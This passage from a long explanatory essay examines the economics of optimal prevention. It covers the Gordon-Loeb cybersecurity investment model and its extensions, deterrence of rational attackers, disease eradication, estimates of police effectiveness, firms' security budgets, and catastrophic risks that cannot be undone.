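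The best choice in the table is $500,000, half the expected loss, though if the firm can choose any amount, the best is about $478,000. A manager who spent $100,000 as a trial would find that it prevented only $34,000 of losses and might conclude that security isn't worth the money. With a curve like this, the firm has to compare whole programmes of spending, because if it stopped when the next dollar prevented less than a dollar of losses, it would spend nothing.

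Hausken's logistic curve violates A3, which requires returns to diminish from the first dollar. Willemson therefore looked for a counterexample that keeps diminishing returns, and found one in

S = v(1 − z/b)^c

for spending up to b, which is the price of complete security. Beyond b, the chance of a breach is zero. If c is greater than 2, the best spending can be as much as ((c − 1)/c)^(c−1) of the expected loss, which approaches 50 percent as c falls towards 2. For a firm with an expected loss of $1 million and a b of $1 million, a c very close to 2 means spending about $500,000 and reducing the expected loss to about $250,000.

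This function doesn't quite satisfy A3 either, because the risk reaches zero at a finite level of spending. Willemson fixes this by replacing the end of the curve, from some point between the best level of spending and b, with a tail that approaches zero without reaching it. The best level of spending stays the same because the curve changes only beyond it.

He then drops the requirement that the second derivative be continuous, which allows any c above 1. The best share can now get arbitrarily close to 100 percent as c approaches 1. It can reach 79 percent when c is 1.1 and 95 percent when c is 1.01. When c is this close to 1, the risk falls almost in proportion to spending until it is nearly gone. If every dollar up to $900,000 prevented $1.11 of expected loss, a firm would want to spend all $900,000.

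Smoothness seems to matter less than Willemson suggests. When c is between 1 and 2, the second derivative causes a problem only at b, and his repair removes that part of the curve. The repaired function can therefore meet all of A1 to A3 and still justify spending close to 100 percent of the expected loss. If so, diminishing returns alone don't support any limit below the expected loss.

These extreme cases matter less in money than their percentages suggest. In the example with c at 1.1, the firm spends 79 percent of its expected loss and still expects to lose another 7 percent, so its total cost is only 14 percent lower than if it had spent nothing. A firm that spends close to 100 percent of its expected loss gains almost nothing by doing so, and would lose little by spending much less.

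### When the limit holds

What the counterexamples lack is a property called log-convexity, which means that the logarithm of S is a convex function of z. In terms of derivatives, it requires

S_zz × S ≥ (S_z)²

In words, each extra dollar must remove no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. This is stricter than ordinary diminishing returns, which require only that each dollar remove no more risk in absolute terms than the one before. In Willemson's example with b at $1 million and c at 2, each extra dollar removes less risk in absolute terms but a larger percentage of what remains. The first $100,000 removes 19 percent of the risk, and the step from $800,000 to $900,000 removes 75 percent of what is then left.

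Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, and Lelarge independently proved that log-convexity is enough for the 37 percent limit to hold. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) points out that both original formulas have this property. The exponential formula is the borderline case, because every dollar removes exactly the same percentage of the remaining breach probability.

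Lelarge's proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the best spending z*. The last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss, which is a fraction 1/R of what remains. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Going back from z* to zero, the expected loss must therefore grow by a factor of at least e^(z*/R), so that

vL ≥ Re^(z*/R)

Now let x stand for z*/R. Rearranging gives

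z*/(vL) ≤ xe^(−x)

The right-hand side is largest when x is 1, where it equals 1/e. A firm therefore reaches the limit only if it spends exactly as much as it still expects to lose.

Lelarge also gives a reason to expect log-convexity in practice. Suppose a firm can choose from many protections, each of which stops a certain percentage of attacks, and that they work independently, so an attacker has to get past every one of them. If one protection lets through half of all attacks and another lets through a fifth, the two together let through a tenth. A sensible firm buys the protections that remove the largest percentage per dollar first. Later purchases then remove smaller percentages per dollar, which is what log-convexity requires. (The argument treats protections as divisible, so that a firm can buy half of one.)

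The assumption that protections work independently is the questionable part. If they all rely on the same administrator's password, an attacker who steals it gets past all of them. Some measures also achieve little alone. If a firm has two unprotected entrances and an attacker can easily use either, guarding the first removes almost none of the risk, while guarding the second removes a much larger percentage.

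*Investing in Cybersecurity* accepts that the 37 percent rule can fail when Lelarge's assumptions don't hold. The limit seems a reasonable guide for a firm adding separate layers to a defence that already works. It doesn't apply to a firm that has to buy most of a system before any of it is useful, and following it could prevent that firm from making the best choice.

### Losses that fall on other people

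The company in the example has so far ignored its customers' $3 million loss. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Zhou, extended the model to include such losses to others, called externalities. They replaced the firm's own loss with the total loss to everyone, so the limit becomes 37 percent of the total expected loss.

| | Company counts only its own loss | Company counts everyone's loss |
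|---|---|---|
| L | $2 million | $5 million |
| Best spending | $279,000 | $412,000 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Company's total cost | $424,000 | $469,000 |
| Customers' expected loss | $216,000 | $87,000 |

Counting customers' losses as well as the company's raises the best security budget by nearly half. The higher budget would leave the company about $46,000 worse off and its customers about $130,000 better off. It is 16 percent of the total expected loss but 41 percent of the company's own, so a finance director who applied the 37 percent limit to the company's own loss would reject the budget that is best for the company and its customers combined.

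Computer networks create another externality, because an infected machine can infect others. In Lelarge's model of a large network, where each user decides whether to invest in protection, users always invest less than would be best for the network, because each can benefit from protection that others pay for. Sometimes protection is worth more to each user when others have it too. Users then have a reason to join in, but the network can also get stuck with little security because everyone is waiting for the others.

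### Owners who dislike risk

Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral firm and remark that a more risk-averse one would spend more, which is often true. Suppose the company's owner has $3 million and logarithmic utility, meaning that she minds losing a given percentage of her wealth equally however rich she is. She would spend about $350,000 on security instead of $279,000, reducing the chance that an attack succeeds from 7.2 percent to 4.4 percent.

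But disliking risk doesn't always justify a larger security budget, although it usually does when the loss is small compared with the owner's wealth. Money spent on security is gone even if the attack succeeds, which is when a poorer owner needs it most. If the owner had only $2.3 million, a breach would leave her with less than $300,000, and each dollar she had already spent on security would be a serious further loss. With the same attitude to risk, she would spend only about $250,000, less than a risk-neutral owner would. An owner who fears ruin might prefer to buy insurance, which pays out after a breach.

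### Attacks that come in bursts

The original model has one period and one threat, but real attacks often arrive in bursts, for example after somebody discovers a new flaw in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models attacks as a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely. The firm can adjust its spending continuously as attacks arrive.

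In Callegaro and colleagues' main example, attacks start at a rate of 27 a year. Each attack raises the rate by 9 a year, and about two-thirds of that increase fades within 24 days. The firm can expect about 61 attacks in the year. If it spends nothing on security, 65 percent of them succeed, and each successful attack costs $10,000 on average. Its security becomes obsolete at a rate of 20 percent a year, so it has to keep spending to maintain the same level of protection. The researchers chose numbers they considered reasonable because they found no reliable estimates of how often a single organization is attacked.

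The best policy is to spend more after a cluster of attacks and less when attacks are less frequent. It reduces the expected loss over the year from about $395,000 to $142,000, before counting the cost of the security. It also makes losses more predictable. In one version, their standard deviation falls from about $119,000 to $51,000.

Callegaro and colleagues compare the best policy, which reacts to each attack, with simpler ones. The best policy yields up to 15 percent more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending if the firm starts with very little security, but only 2.6 percent more if it starts with a lot. They also consider a firm that plans its spending in advance and ignores the clustering of attacks. If that firm expects the right number of attacks, its net benefit is only 0.04 to 0.6 percent lower than that of a firm that reacts to each attack. If it expects 27 attacks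 instead of 61, and starts with no added security, the reacting firm does 7.6 to 11.4 percent better.

In this example, estimating the average number of attacks correctly matters far more than modelling when they arrive. Callegaro and colleagues still stress clustering, partly because the best policy is to spend much more when attacks cluster strongly than when they cluster weakly. But by their own formula, the strongly clustered version also has more attacks, about 61 a year compared with about 33, so much of the extra spending may be a response to the higher number of attacks.

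Clustering might matter more under other assumptions. The model assumes a risk-neutral firm, which doesn't mind whether ten breaches come in one week or over a year. The model also assumes that a breach costs the same on average during a burst as at any other time. Callegaro and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic, because the cost of breaches can rise along with their number during a burst, and a firm whose staff are already dealing with one breach may be slower to contain the next.

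## When does the same reasoning recommend zero?

The shop owner, the state and the firm in the earlier examples all stop short of zero because further prevention would cost more than the harm it avoids. The same rule leads to zero when preventing even the last remaining harm is worth the cost. Zero can also be best if reaching it brings a benefit that almost reaching it does not, such as no longer having to pay for prevention.

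### When each offence does enough harm

In the example, the 1,000 potential offenders have possible gains that run evenly from $0 to $1,000, the fine is $2,000, and the state pays $5,000,000 × p² to convict offenders with probability p. If we ignore offenders' gains, the best p depends on how much harm each offence does.

| Harm per offence | Best p | Offences left | Enforcement cost |
|---|---|---|---|
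| $500 | 0.10 | 800 | $50,000 |
| $1,500 | 0.30 | 400 | $450,000 |
| $2,000 | 0.40 | 200 | $800,000 |
| $2,500 | 0.50 | 0 | $1,250,000 |
| $10,000 | 0.50 | 0 | $1,250,000 |

When each offence does $2,500 of harm, raising p by one percentage point prevents $50,000 of harm, slightly more than the $49,500 that the last and most expensive point costs. The best number of offences is then zero, a corner solution. For more harmful offences, the best number is still zero and p stays at 0.50, because nobody is left to deter. An economist who counts offenders' gains would put the threshold for zero at $3,500 of harm per offence, since the last person deterred would have gained almost $1,000.

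Greater harm doesn't always make the optimal number of crimes exactly zero. Each extra guard at the shop only halves the remaining thefts, so even if each theft cost $1 million, the owner should hire 16 guards and would still expect a theft about once every 650 years, which for most purposes is the same as none. The state can reach exactly zero because preventing the last offence costs a finite amount.

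Stigler expected states to come close to complete enforcement "only in crimes of enormous importance". One of his examples shows how hard it is to tell from a budget whether a state has gone too far. The US Secret Service reported that counterfeit money cost the public about $1.66 million in the 1967 fiscal year. Stigler guessed that the agency spent half of its $17 million budget on counterfeiting, or roughly five dollars for every dollar the public lost. This spending may not have been excessive, because the losses might have been far larger if the agency had spent less. Stigler wanted the agency to ask whether another dollar of enforcement, after subtracting any fines it brought in, would reduce the counterfeit money passed by a dollar.

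### An attacker who gives up

Gordon and Loeb's firm never reaches zero breaches, partly because they assume that attackers don't respond to its defences. Ebel and Mitra (2023), in *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, drop that assumption. In their model, the defender first spends money to lower s, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The attacker then observes s and decides how many attempts to make. They adapted the model from one that the RAND Corporation considered for weapons deployment around 1951.

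If each attempt costs c, a breach is worth G to the attacker, and he makes y independent attempts, his expected profit is

G[1 − (1 − s)^y] − cy

The first small amount of effort brings in −G ln(1 − s) per attempt, and later effort brings in less, because an earlier attempt may already have succeeded. If even the first effort does not cover its cost, a rational attacker stays away. This happens when

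s ≤ 1 − e^(−c/G)

The defender can therefore prevent every attack by making attacks unprofitable, even if the system is imperfect. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of doing so the "Price of Deterrence".

They illustrate it with a case in which a breach costs the defender 10 and earns the attacker 10, each attempt costs 1, and 75 percent of attempts succeed before the defender spends anything on security. If each unit is $1,000, spending z thousand dollars lowers the chance of success to 0.75/(z + 1), which is Gordon and Loeb's power formula with both productivity measures set to 1. The threshold is 9.5 percent. The following figures are calculated from Ebel and Mitra's formulas.

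| Spending on defence | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% | $9,280 | $9,280 |
| $2,000 | 25% | 3.7 | 65% | $6,520 | $8,520 |
| $4,000 | 15% | 3.0 | 38% | $3,850 | $7,850 |
| $6,000 | 10.7% | 1.1 | 12% | $1,180 | $7,180 |
| $6,880 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% | $0 | $6,880 |

The defender's cheapest choice is to spend $6,880 and have no attacks. At first the attacker responds to better defences by trying harder, which Ebel and Mitra compare to an arms race. Once the defender has spent a little over $2,000, the attacker starts to cut back, and each further dollar reduces both the number of attempts (which can be fractional in the model) and the chance that each one succeeds. As a result, the returns hardly diminish. The first dollar prevents about $1.56 of expected loss and the last still prevents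 about $1.33, so the defender saves money by continuing to spend until the attacks stop.

A log-convex breach probability function guarantees the 37 percent limit when attackers don't respond to the defender. The function here is log-convex, but the limit fails because the attacker does respond. If the same defender faced one attempt whatever he did, he would spend about $1,740, or 23 percent of an expected loss of $7,500. Against an attacker who responds, he should spend 74 percent of the $9,280 he would expect to lose if he spent nothing. Ebel and Mitra find that the best budget can approach the whole cost of a breach.

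### If attacks become cheaper

The result depends on how much an attempt costs. Suppose automation reduces the cost from $1,000 to $100 and changes nothing else. Attacking is now worthwhile unless fewer than about 1 percent of attempts succeed. By the same arithmetic, making the system that secure would cost $74,400, while doing nothing extra would lead to an expected loss of $9,930. A partial defence would also cost more than it saves, because each dollar now prevents at most about 16 cents of expected loss. The cheapest choice is therefore no extra defence.

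So the same rule can lead to either extreme. The defender should stop all attacks when an attempt costs more than about $750, and spend nothing extra when it costs less than about $640. A partial defence is best only in the narrow range between those two figures.

Automation might make defence cheaper as well. If the defender could also do the same work for a tenth of the price, stopping all attacks would cost $7,440 and would again be the best choice. When an attempt costs $100, stopping all attacks becomes the best choice once defence is about 7.5 times cheaper. Whether cheaper attacks make zero a worse target therefore depends on how fast the costs of attack and defence fall, which Ebel and Mitra don't estimate.

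A small difference in the initial vulnerability can also switch the best policy from deterring every attack to spending nothing. In another of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a breach costs $100,000, an attempt costs $10,000, and the breach probability follows Gordon and Loeb's exponential formula. If 79 percent of attempts would succeed without any spending on defense, their formulas imply that the defender should spend about $89,800 and suffer no attacks. If 80 percent would succeed, the formulas imply that he should spend nothing and expect to lose about $93,800. A defender could easily misjudge his vulnerability by one percentage point, but the mistake would cost him little because the two policies cost almost the same near the switching point. However, the policies have very different consequences for anyone else a breach would harm.

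### When reaching zero ends the cost of prevention

A state that deters every offence this year has to pay for enforcement again next year, because the potential offenders are still there. Vaccination against an infectious disease, by contrast, can stop once the disease is gone everywhere. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, distinguishes controlling a disease, which means limiting its spread, from eliminating it in one area and from eradicating it everywhere. He calls the value of the future vaccinations that eradication makes unnecessary a "dividend".

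Suppose a vaccination programme has almost eradicated a disease. Vaccinating slightly more people would prevent only a few more infections in the short run, so it might not seem worthwhile if we compared only this year's costs and benefits. But it would also eradicate the disease, which would end the cost of vaccination for good. Barrett concludes that if eradication is feasible, keeping a disease at a very low level indefinitely is never the best choice, and the world should either eradicate it or accept a lower level of control. Barrett and Hoel (2007) derive the same result from a dynamic model, and find that under special conditions the only sensible choices are to eradicate the disease or not to vaccinate at all.

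The dividend from eradicating smallpox was large. Rich countries had eliminated the disease within their borders before the global campaign began, yet the United States was still spending about $150 million a year on vaccination. Barrett estimates that international funding for eradication totaled about $100 million over roughly ten years, and that the world gains about $1.35 billion a year from it. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that yearly benefit is worth $45 billion, or 450 times the cost. These figures are rough, but eradication would have been an excellent investment even if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

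Eradicating a disease can save money even when the last cases are the most expensive to deal with. *Financial and Economic Costs of the Elimination and Eradication of Onchocerciasis* models treatment for river blindness, a parasitic disease, in Africa from 2013 to 2045. Under eradication, the cost per treatment falls at first and then rises to $3.90, while under continued control it falls to $0.90. Eradication is still cheaper overall, at $2.7 billion compared with $4.3 billion, because treatment eventually stops. An intermediate plan, called elimination, costs $2.9 billion. Moving from elimination to eradication saves an estimated $144 million, but the estimates range from a saving of $462 million to an extra cost of $25 million. The case for this final step is therefore much weaker than the case for abandoning indefinite control.

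All of this depends on reaching zero. When Barrett wrote in 2004, the polio programme expected to reach zero cases by around 2005. Memish and Ahmed (2026), in *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed*, report that Afghanistan has had 42 cases of wild polio so far this year, twice as many as in the whole of 2025, and that Pakistan has had seven. Wild polio cases have fallen by more than 99 percent since 1988, which is a huge benefit in itself, but the world is still paying to keep them down.

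Barrett explains that the last cases are so hard to get rid of because eradication succeeds only if every country eliminates the disease, including the one where conditions are worst. Some countries may have no reason to eliminate it unless all the others do, and others may not gain enough to do so even then. Rich countries can sometimes solve this by paying for elimination in those countries, since they also benefit from eradication.

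A government considering eradication should therefore multiply the dividend by the chance of success. On Barrett's smallpox figures, the campaign was worth trying if its chance of success was at least 1 in 450, assuming that failure would have brought no benefit. Few projects have such a large margin. Stopping vaccination also carries a risk, because if the disease returned, the population would have little immunity.

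Most crime is like a disease that can come back at any time. New people grow up and former offenders start again, so a state that stopped policing after a year without theft would soon have thieves again. The reasoning about eradication fits better when one payment permanently removes an opportunity for crime, as with the hypothetical $2,000 lock that stopped every theft from the shop. If the lock lasted ten years, it would cost about $200 a year, which makes zero thefts far cheaper than paying two guards and losing 25 items.

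### People whom deterrence does not reach

Deterrence works only on people who compare what they expect to gain with what they expect to lose. Suppose ten of the 1,000 potential offenders would offend whatever the expected fine, perhaps because they are enraged or sure that nobody will catch them. At p = 0.50 the other 990 obey the law and ten offences remain. Raising p further costs more and deters nobody else, however much harm the ten offences do. To stop them, the state would need a different method, such as making the offence physically harder to commit, which would have its own costs.

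The problem is worse for the defender who spent $6,880 to make attacks unprofitable. Each attempt would still have a 9.5 percent chance of success, so an attacker who didn't care about money and tried ten times would have a 63 percent chance of getting in. Including the money spent on defence, this attacker would cost the defender about $13,200 on average, compared with about $10,000 if the defender had spent nothing and almost certainly been breached. Ebel and Mitra assume a rational attacker throughout, and suggest that future work should examine the worst case to allow for an irrational one.

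Making breaches unprofitable would not prevent accidents, because an employee who emails a customer list to the wrong address gains nothing by it. A fine for carelessness might encourage him to check the address, but careful people still make mistakes, and every extra check takes time and still misses some of those mistakes.

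## Do real police forces and security budgets sit near the optimum?

The examples so far used invented figures for how much harm an extra dollar of prevention stops. If researchers can estimate that figure from real data, they can check whether a budget is near its optimum, where the last dollar stops about a dollar of harm.

The total cost of crime can't show whether there are too many police or too few, because it doesn't measure how much crime one more officer would prevent. Becker put the total at about $21 billion for the United States in 1965, almost 4 percent of national income, including what people spent on protecting themselves. Chalfin and McCrary's *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2015) estimates that seven serious offences cost residents of 242 American cities $995 per person in 2010, or 3.8 percent of income. The two percentages are close only by coincidence, since Becker included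 gambling and spending on police and valued murders by lost earnings, while Chalfin and McCrary leave out both gambling and police spending and value each murder at $7 million.

### What another police officer prevents

Early studies that compared police numbers with crime rates often found that police had almost no effect on crime, or even seemed to increase it. The usual explanation is that cities hire officers when they expect crime to rise. Chalfin and McCrary also blame large errors in the official counts of officers. According to FBI data, New York had 37,240 officers in 2002, 28,614 in 2003 and 35,513 in 2004, but the department's own records show 36,700 for 2003. Errors like this make police seem less effective than they are, because crime doesn't respond to a drop in officers that never happened.

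Chalfin and McCrary therefore used a second count, which the Census Bureau collects separately. The errors in the two counts appear to be mostly unrelated, so a change that shows up in both is probably real. They compared yearly changes in police numbers and crime from 1960 to 2010, and found effects four or five times as large as those from uncorrected data. A 10 percent larger force reduces murders by about 6.7 percent and the total cost of crime by about 4.7 percent.

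Police cost the average resident of these cities $341 in 2010. A 1 percent larger force would therefore cost $3.41 more per resident and prevent 0.47 percent of the $995 in harm, or $4.68. That is about $1.37 of harm prevented for each extra dollar. Chalfin and McCrary's published estimate is somewhat higher, at $1.63, but it falls to $1.31 if they count the cost of imprisoning the people the new officers arrest.

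These estimates depend heavily on the value of a statistical life, which is the dollar value of preventing one death, inferred from how people trade money against small risks to their own lives. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the value is $7 million.

| Value of preventing one murder | Harm prevented by an extra dollar of policing |
|---|---|
| $1 million | about $0.40 |
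| $7 million | $1.63 |
| $10 million | about $2 |
| $28 million | about $6 |

The estimated return on police spending rises almost in a straight line with the value placed on a life, so the break-even value is about $4 million. Chalfin and McCrary report that studies of people's choices about work give an average value of $9.5 million, while studies of other choices average $4 million. A city that used the first average would hire more officers, and one that used the second would keep its force about the same size. One estimate, based on speed limits, implies a return of $0.80 per dollar spent, which would mean there are too many police.

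Murder matters this much because it makes up 60 percent of the cost of crime in these cities, although it is the rarest of the seven offences. Suppose a 10 percent larger force reduced every property crime by 10 percent but had no effect on violence. The total cost of crime would fall by 0.7 percent, but it would have to fall by 3.4 percent to pay for the extra officers.

Murders are also so rare that their number varies widely from year to year, which makes the effect of police on them hard to measure. Even at $7 million a life, the statistical margin of error runs from roughly $0.45 to $2.80 of harm prevented per dollar spent on police. Chalfin and McCrary still consider their estimate conservative, because it doesn't correct for cities hiring more police when crime rises and it ignores offences such as drunk driving. Their conclusion that American cities have too few police seems more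 likely than not, but the data don't rule out that they have too many.

### The costs that a police budget leaves out

*Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) extended the data to 2018 and added a second method, based on the federal grants that cities have received since 1994 to hire officers. The timing of these grants leads to changes in police numbers that aren't simply responses to crime. Depending on the method, each extra officer prevents between 0.06 and 0.1 homicides a year. At $158,000 an officer, a city pays between $1.6 million and $2.7 million to save a life.

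This is a much better return than the earlier study suggests. Chalfin and McCrary's averages for 2010 imply only about 0.02 murders prevented per officer, or roughly $6 million a life. Part of the gap is probably because the newer estimates average over decades that include the more violent years around 1990. A city deciding how many officers to hire now would want to know the return at today's murder rate, which could be well below the historical average.

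Each extra officer also makes 7 to 22 more arrests a year for minor offences such as drug possession and breaking liquor laws, or 120 to 220 for each life saved. Chalfin and colleagues estimate 7 to 10 incidents in which police use force for each life saved, though only roughly, because nobody collects national figures. Relative to population, the fall in homicides is about twice as large for Black victims as for white ones, and one of the two methods suggests that the increase in arrests for drug possession and liquor offences is 2.5 to 3 times as large for Black people.

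Whether these costs outweigh the lives saved depends on how much harm a minor arrest does. If a life is valued at $7 million, each arrest would have to do between $25,000 and $36,000 of net harm to cancel the benefit from fewer homicides. At $4 million a life, about $11,000 would be enough. A night in a cell is unlikely to do that much harm, but an arrest that leads to a lost job or a criminal record might.

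Even if a dollar spent on police returns more than a dollar, spending it on something else might return more. Chalfin and colleagues list other measures with promising evidence, including street lighting, restoring vacant lots, summer jobs and cognitive behavioural therapy. Their estimates hold each city's total spending constant, so they measure an officer's effect relative to whatever the city would otherwise have bought, which may not have been any of these measures.

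### Officers or longer sentences

A state can also spend the money on keeping offenders in prison for longer. Chalfin and McCrary put the cost at $33,089 a year per prisoner, so an extra year has to prevent at least that much harm to be worthwhile, and more if the prisoner's own losses count. If a murder does $7 million of harm, preventing one for every 210 extra years of imprisonment would be enough. To match the return they estimate for spending on police, each extra year would have to prevent about $54,000 of harm.

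How much crime an extra year in prison prevents depends on who serves it, because a prolific burglar of twenty would probably commit far more offences if free than a man of sixty. Much of the benefit of policing seems to come without prison. Chalfin and colleagues found that each extra officer prevents between 18 and 24 serious offences a year, while arrests for serious offences fall slightly. They infer that officers reduce crime mainly by deterring people rather than by locking them up. The early studies that Becker cited also found that the chance of conviction usually mattered more than the length of the sentence. Both findings favour hiring officers over lengthening sentences, though neither directly measures the return to an extra year in prison.

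### What firms spend on security and what they lose

Researchers know much less about returns to security spending. In IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), a survey of 587 security chiefs, the average security budget was 0.69 percent of revenue and 10.9 percent of IT spending. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026), which covers retail and hospitality, gives an average of 0.75 percent of revenue, but the median firm spent no more than 0.5 percent.

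The fullest recent figures on losses come from Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on public records of incidents from 2008 to 2024. A typical firm now has a 9.3 percent chance of at least one significant incident in a year. Over the last ten years of the data, the median loss was $603,000 but the mean was $14 million, because a few losses were very large.

How security budgets compare with expected losses depends heavily on the few most expensive incidents. The median incident in 2024 cost 0.65 percent of the firm's revenue. If every incident cost that much, a 9.3 percent chance of one each year would make the expected loss 0.06 percent of revenue, less than a tenth of the average budget. But the worst 5 percent of incidents each cost more than 117 percent of revenue. They add at least 0.54 percent of revenue to the expected loss, bringing it close to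 the average budget.

Many of those ruinous losses probably fell on small firms, so larger firms need a separate comparison. A firm with revenue of $500 million would spend about $3.5 million on security at the average rate. Among firms of its size, only one incident in twenty costs more than $12.3 million. Even if every incident cost that much, a 9.3 percent chance of an incident would make the expected loss $1.1 million, about a third of the budget. But larger firms have more incidents than smaller ones, and the rarest losses can be well above $12.3 million.

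Such a firm may still be spending the right amount, because these losses happened despite the security that firms already had, and a firm at its optimum can spend several times what it still expects to lose. In the earlier example with the exponential formula, the firms with $2 million and $200 million at stake both still expect to lose about $144,000 at their best budgets, although the second spends more than three times as much as the first. To judge its budget, a firm needs to know what it would lose without the spending. The 37 percent limit uses the same figure, but breach records don't contain it.

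An older comparison has the same weakness. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) describes Sasha Romanosky's finding that a typical breach cost about $200,000, roughly a firm's annual security budget, and that most cost less than 0.4 percent of revenue. RAND offered this as a possible reason why companies don't invest more in security. Bruce Schneier's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (Schneier on Security) took this to mean that firms often do well to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. That may be true of a typical breach, but the figures for one leave out the rare huge breaches and the losses to customers that the firm never pays for.

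### Why nobody can easily plot the breach curve

To find the best budget, a firm needs to know its breach probability function, which researchers could in principle measure by experiment. Suppose they randomly gave a new security measure to some firms and not to others, and followed them all for a year. If the yearly chance of an incident were 9.3 percent, they would need about 470 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect of a measure that halved the risk. For a measure that reduced the risk by a tenth, they would need nearly 15,000 in each. The last dollar of a large budget usually has a small effect, so the part of the function that determines the optimum is the hardest to measure.

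Instead, researchers usually have to compare firms as they are, and they face the same problem that misled the early police studies. Firms that expect more attacks buy more security, which can make security look useless or harmful. Cyentia Institute found that the chance of an incident more than doubled over about 15 years for firms with revenue below $100 million and fell for the very largest firms. Bigger budgets might explain the fall, but so might stricter regulation or criminals turning to easier targets. The researchers admit that they can't tell which from their data.

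The records are also incomplete. Many incidents never become public, others do so only months later, and a change in disclosure law can look like a change in risk. Blocked attacks usually leave no public record, so a firm with no breaches may have excellent defences or may have been lucky. The police studies could at least count murders, which are hard to hide.

Samples of known breaches are also incomplete. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) studied 600 organizations that had all suffered a breach, so it can't show how spending affects the chance of one. It also excludes the largest breaches, covering only those that involved between 2,960 and 113,620 records. Insurance claims suggest that this exclusion could matter a lot. In NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025), 0.7 percent of claims from smaller companies reached $5 million, compared with 24 percent of claims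 from companies with revenue of at least $2 billion.

Without a measured curve, managers set budgets by other means. *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink* (Hinton, 2026) reports on this year's IANS survey, in which the median budget didn't grow. Of the security chiefs whose budgets shrank, 78 percent cited company-wide cost-cutting. Of those whose budgets grew, 48 percent cited increased risk, but only 3 percent cited a major breach in their industry. Budgets grew by 14 percent on average at companies backed by venture capital and by 1 percent in government. Fast-growing companies do have more to protect each year, but a bad year for sales doesn't reduce a firm's need for security.

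### Which way society errs

On balance, the evidence suggests that police prevent too little serious violence. This shortfall grew in many cities after the financial crisis, when nearly three quarters of those in Chalfin and McCrary's sample reduced their officers per head between 2008 and 2011. Police may also enforce minor laws too much. Chalfin and colleagues suggest that a city could keep its officers, decriminalize the possession of small amounts of drugs, and focus police on the most serious offences, which might save as many lives with fewer arrests.

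The data don't show whether firms spend too much or too little on security for their own interests. The argument that they spend too little for society's rests mainly on the theory that firms ignore losses that fall on other people. Police researchers have five decades of data from 242 cities, yet their estimates of the harm prevented by a dollar of police spending range from 40 cents to six dollars, depending mostly on the value they give to a life. Security researchers can't yet give even a range that wide with much confidence, although they have thousands of reported incidents every quarter.

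## What changes when a single loss cannot be undone?

Gordon and Loeb restrict their model of security spending to losses below some very large, unspecified amount. They did not intend it for national assets or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic, because few people are risk-neutral about such losses. Most would rather pay the expected loss for certain than run the risk.

An unrecoverable failure is a loss after which nobody can restore the previous state or correct the mistake, such as a person's death or the extinction of a species. Dislike of risk is only one of the complications such failures introduce. A small yearly chance of one adds up over time, and the average outcome is a poor forecast for people who get only one try. The same money may also be needed to prevent several possible catastrophes.

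### A small risk repeated every year

A shop owner can tolerate 25 thefts a year indefinitely because he can restock the shelves. An unrecoverable failure can happen only once, so the important quantity is the chance of avoiding it over the whole period. That chance depends on the hazard rate, which is the probability that the failure happens in a given year if it has not happened already. If the hazard rate is h every year, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n.

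| Hazard rate | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0% |
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% in the first decade, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third, and so on | 75% | 59% | 47% |
| 1% in the first decade, halving every decade | 82% | 82% | 82% |

A society with a constant hazard of 0.1 percent does best over the first century. After about 200 years it falls behind the society that started at 1 percent and kept halving its hazard, and in the long run it almost certainly fails.

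A society has a lasting chance of survival only if the sum of all its future hazards is finite. A falling hazard does not guarantee this. In the third row, the hazard shrinks towards zero, but the yearly hazards still add up without limit, so the chance of survival also shrinks towards zero.

The value of prevention today also depends on how the hazard changes later. If it stays at 1 percent a year forever, the expected future is about 100 years long, and removing this year's risk adds about one year. If it instead falls to 0.01 percent after a century, the expected future is about 3,700 years long, and removing this year's risk adds about 38 years. Prevention now is therefore worth more to someone who expects the hazard to fall, provided she cares about people who will live that far ahead.

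### Only one try

Suppose a gambler starts with $100 and bets all his money on each toss of a coin. Heads triples it and tails loses it. Each toss raises his wealth by 50 percent on average, so after 20 tosses the average is more than $330,000. But he has less than one chance in a million of having any money left, because he would need 20 heads in a row. The average comes entirely from the roughly $350 billion he would then have.

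An insurer can treat the ruin of one firm as an ordinary cost because it has thousands of other customers. Humanity as a whole is more like a gambler who can lose everything, because nobody could pay out after a disaster that destroyed everyone.

Probabilities can still guide a decision made only once, even though the results won't average out over many trials. Someone who has to cross a river once should prefer a bridge with a 1 percent chance of collapsing to one with a 10 percent chance.

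However, the probabilities are much harder to estimate. The shop owner learns within a year how many thefts a guard prevents. A society with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year has a 61 percent chance of getting through a century unharmed, so a century without failure is weak evidence that its hazard is lower than that. To rule out a hazard of 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, it would need about 3,000 years without a failure.

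### When people could lose almost everything

Economists often describe dislike of risk with the utility function

U(C) = C^(1−η)/(1 − η)

where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. An extra dollar is then worth C^(−η), so if η is 2, someone who has lost half her consumption values it four times as much as before. The following figures use this function, with η at 2, for a 1 percent chance of losing various shares of consumption.

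| Share of consumption lost | Expected loss | Highest price worth paying to remove the risk |
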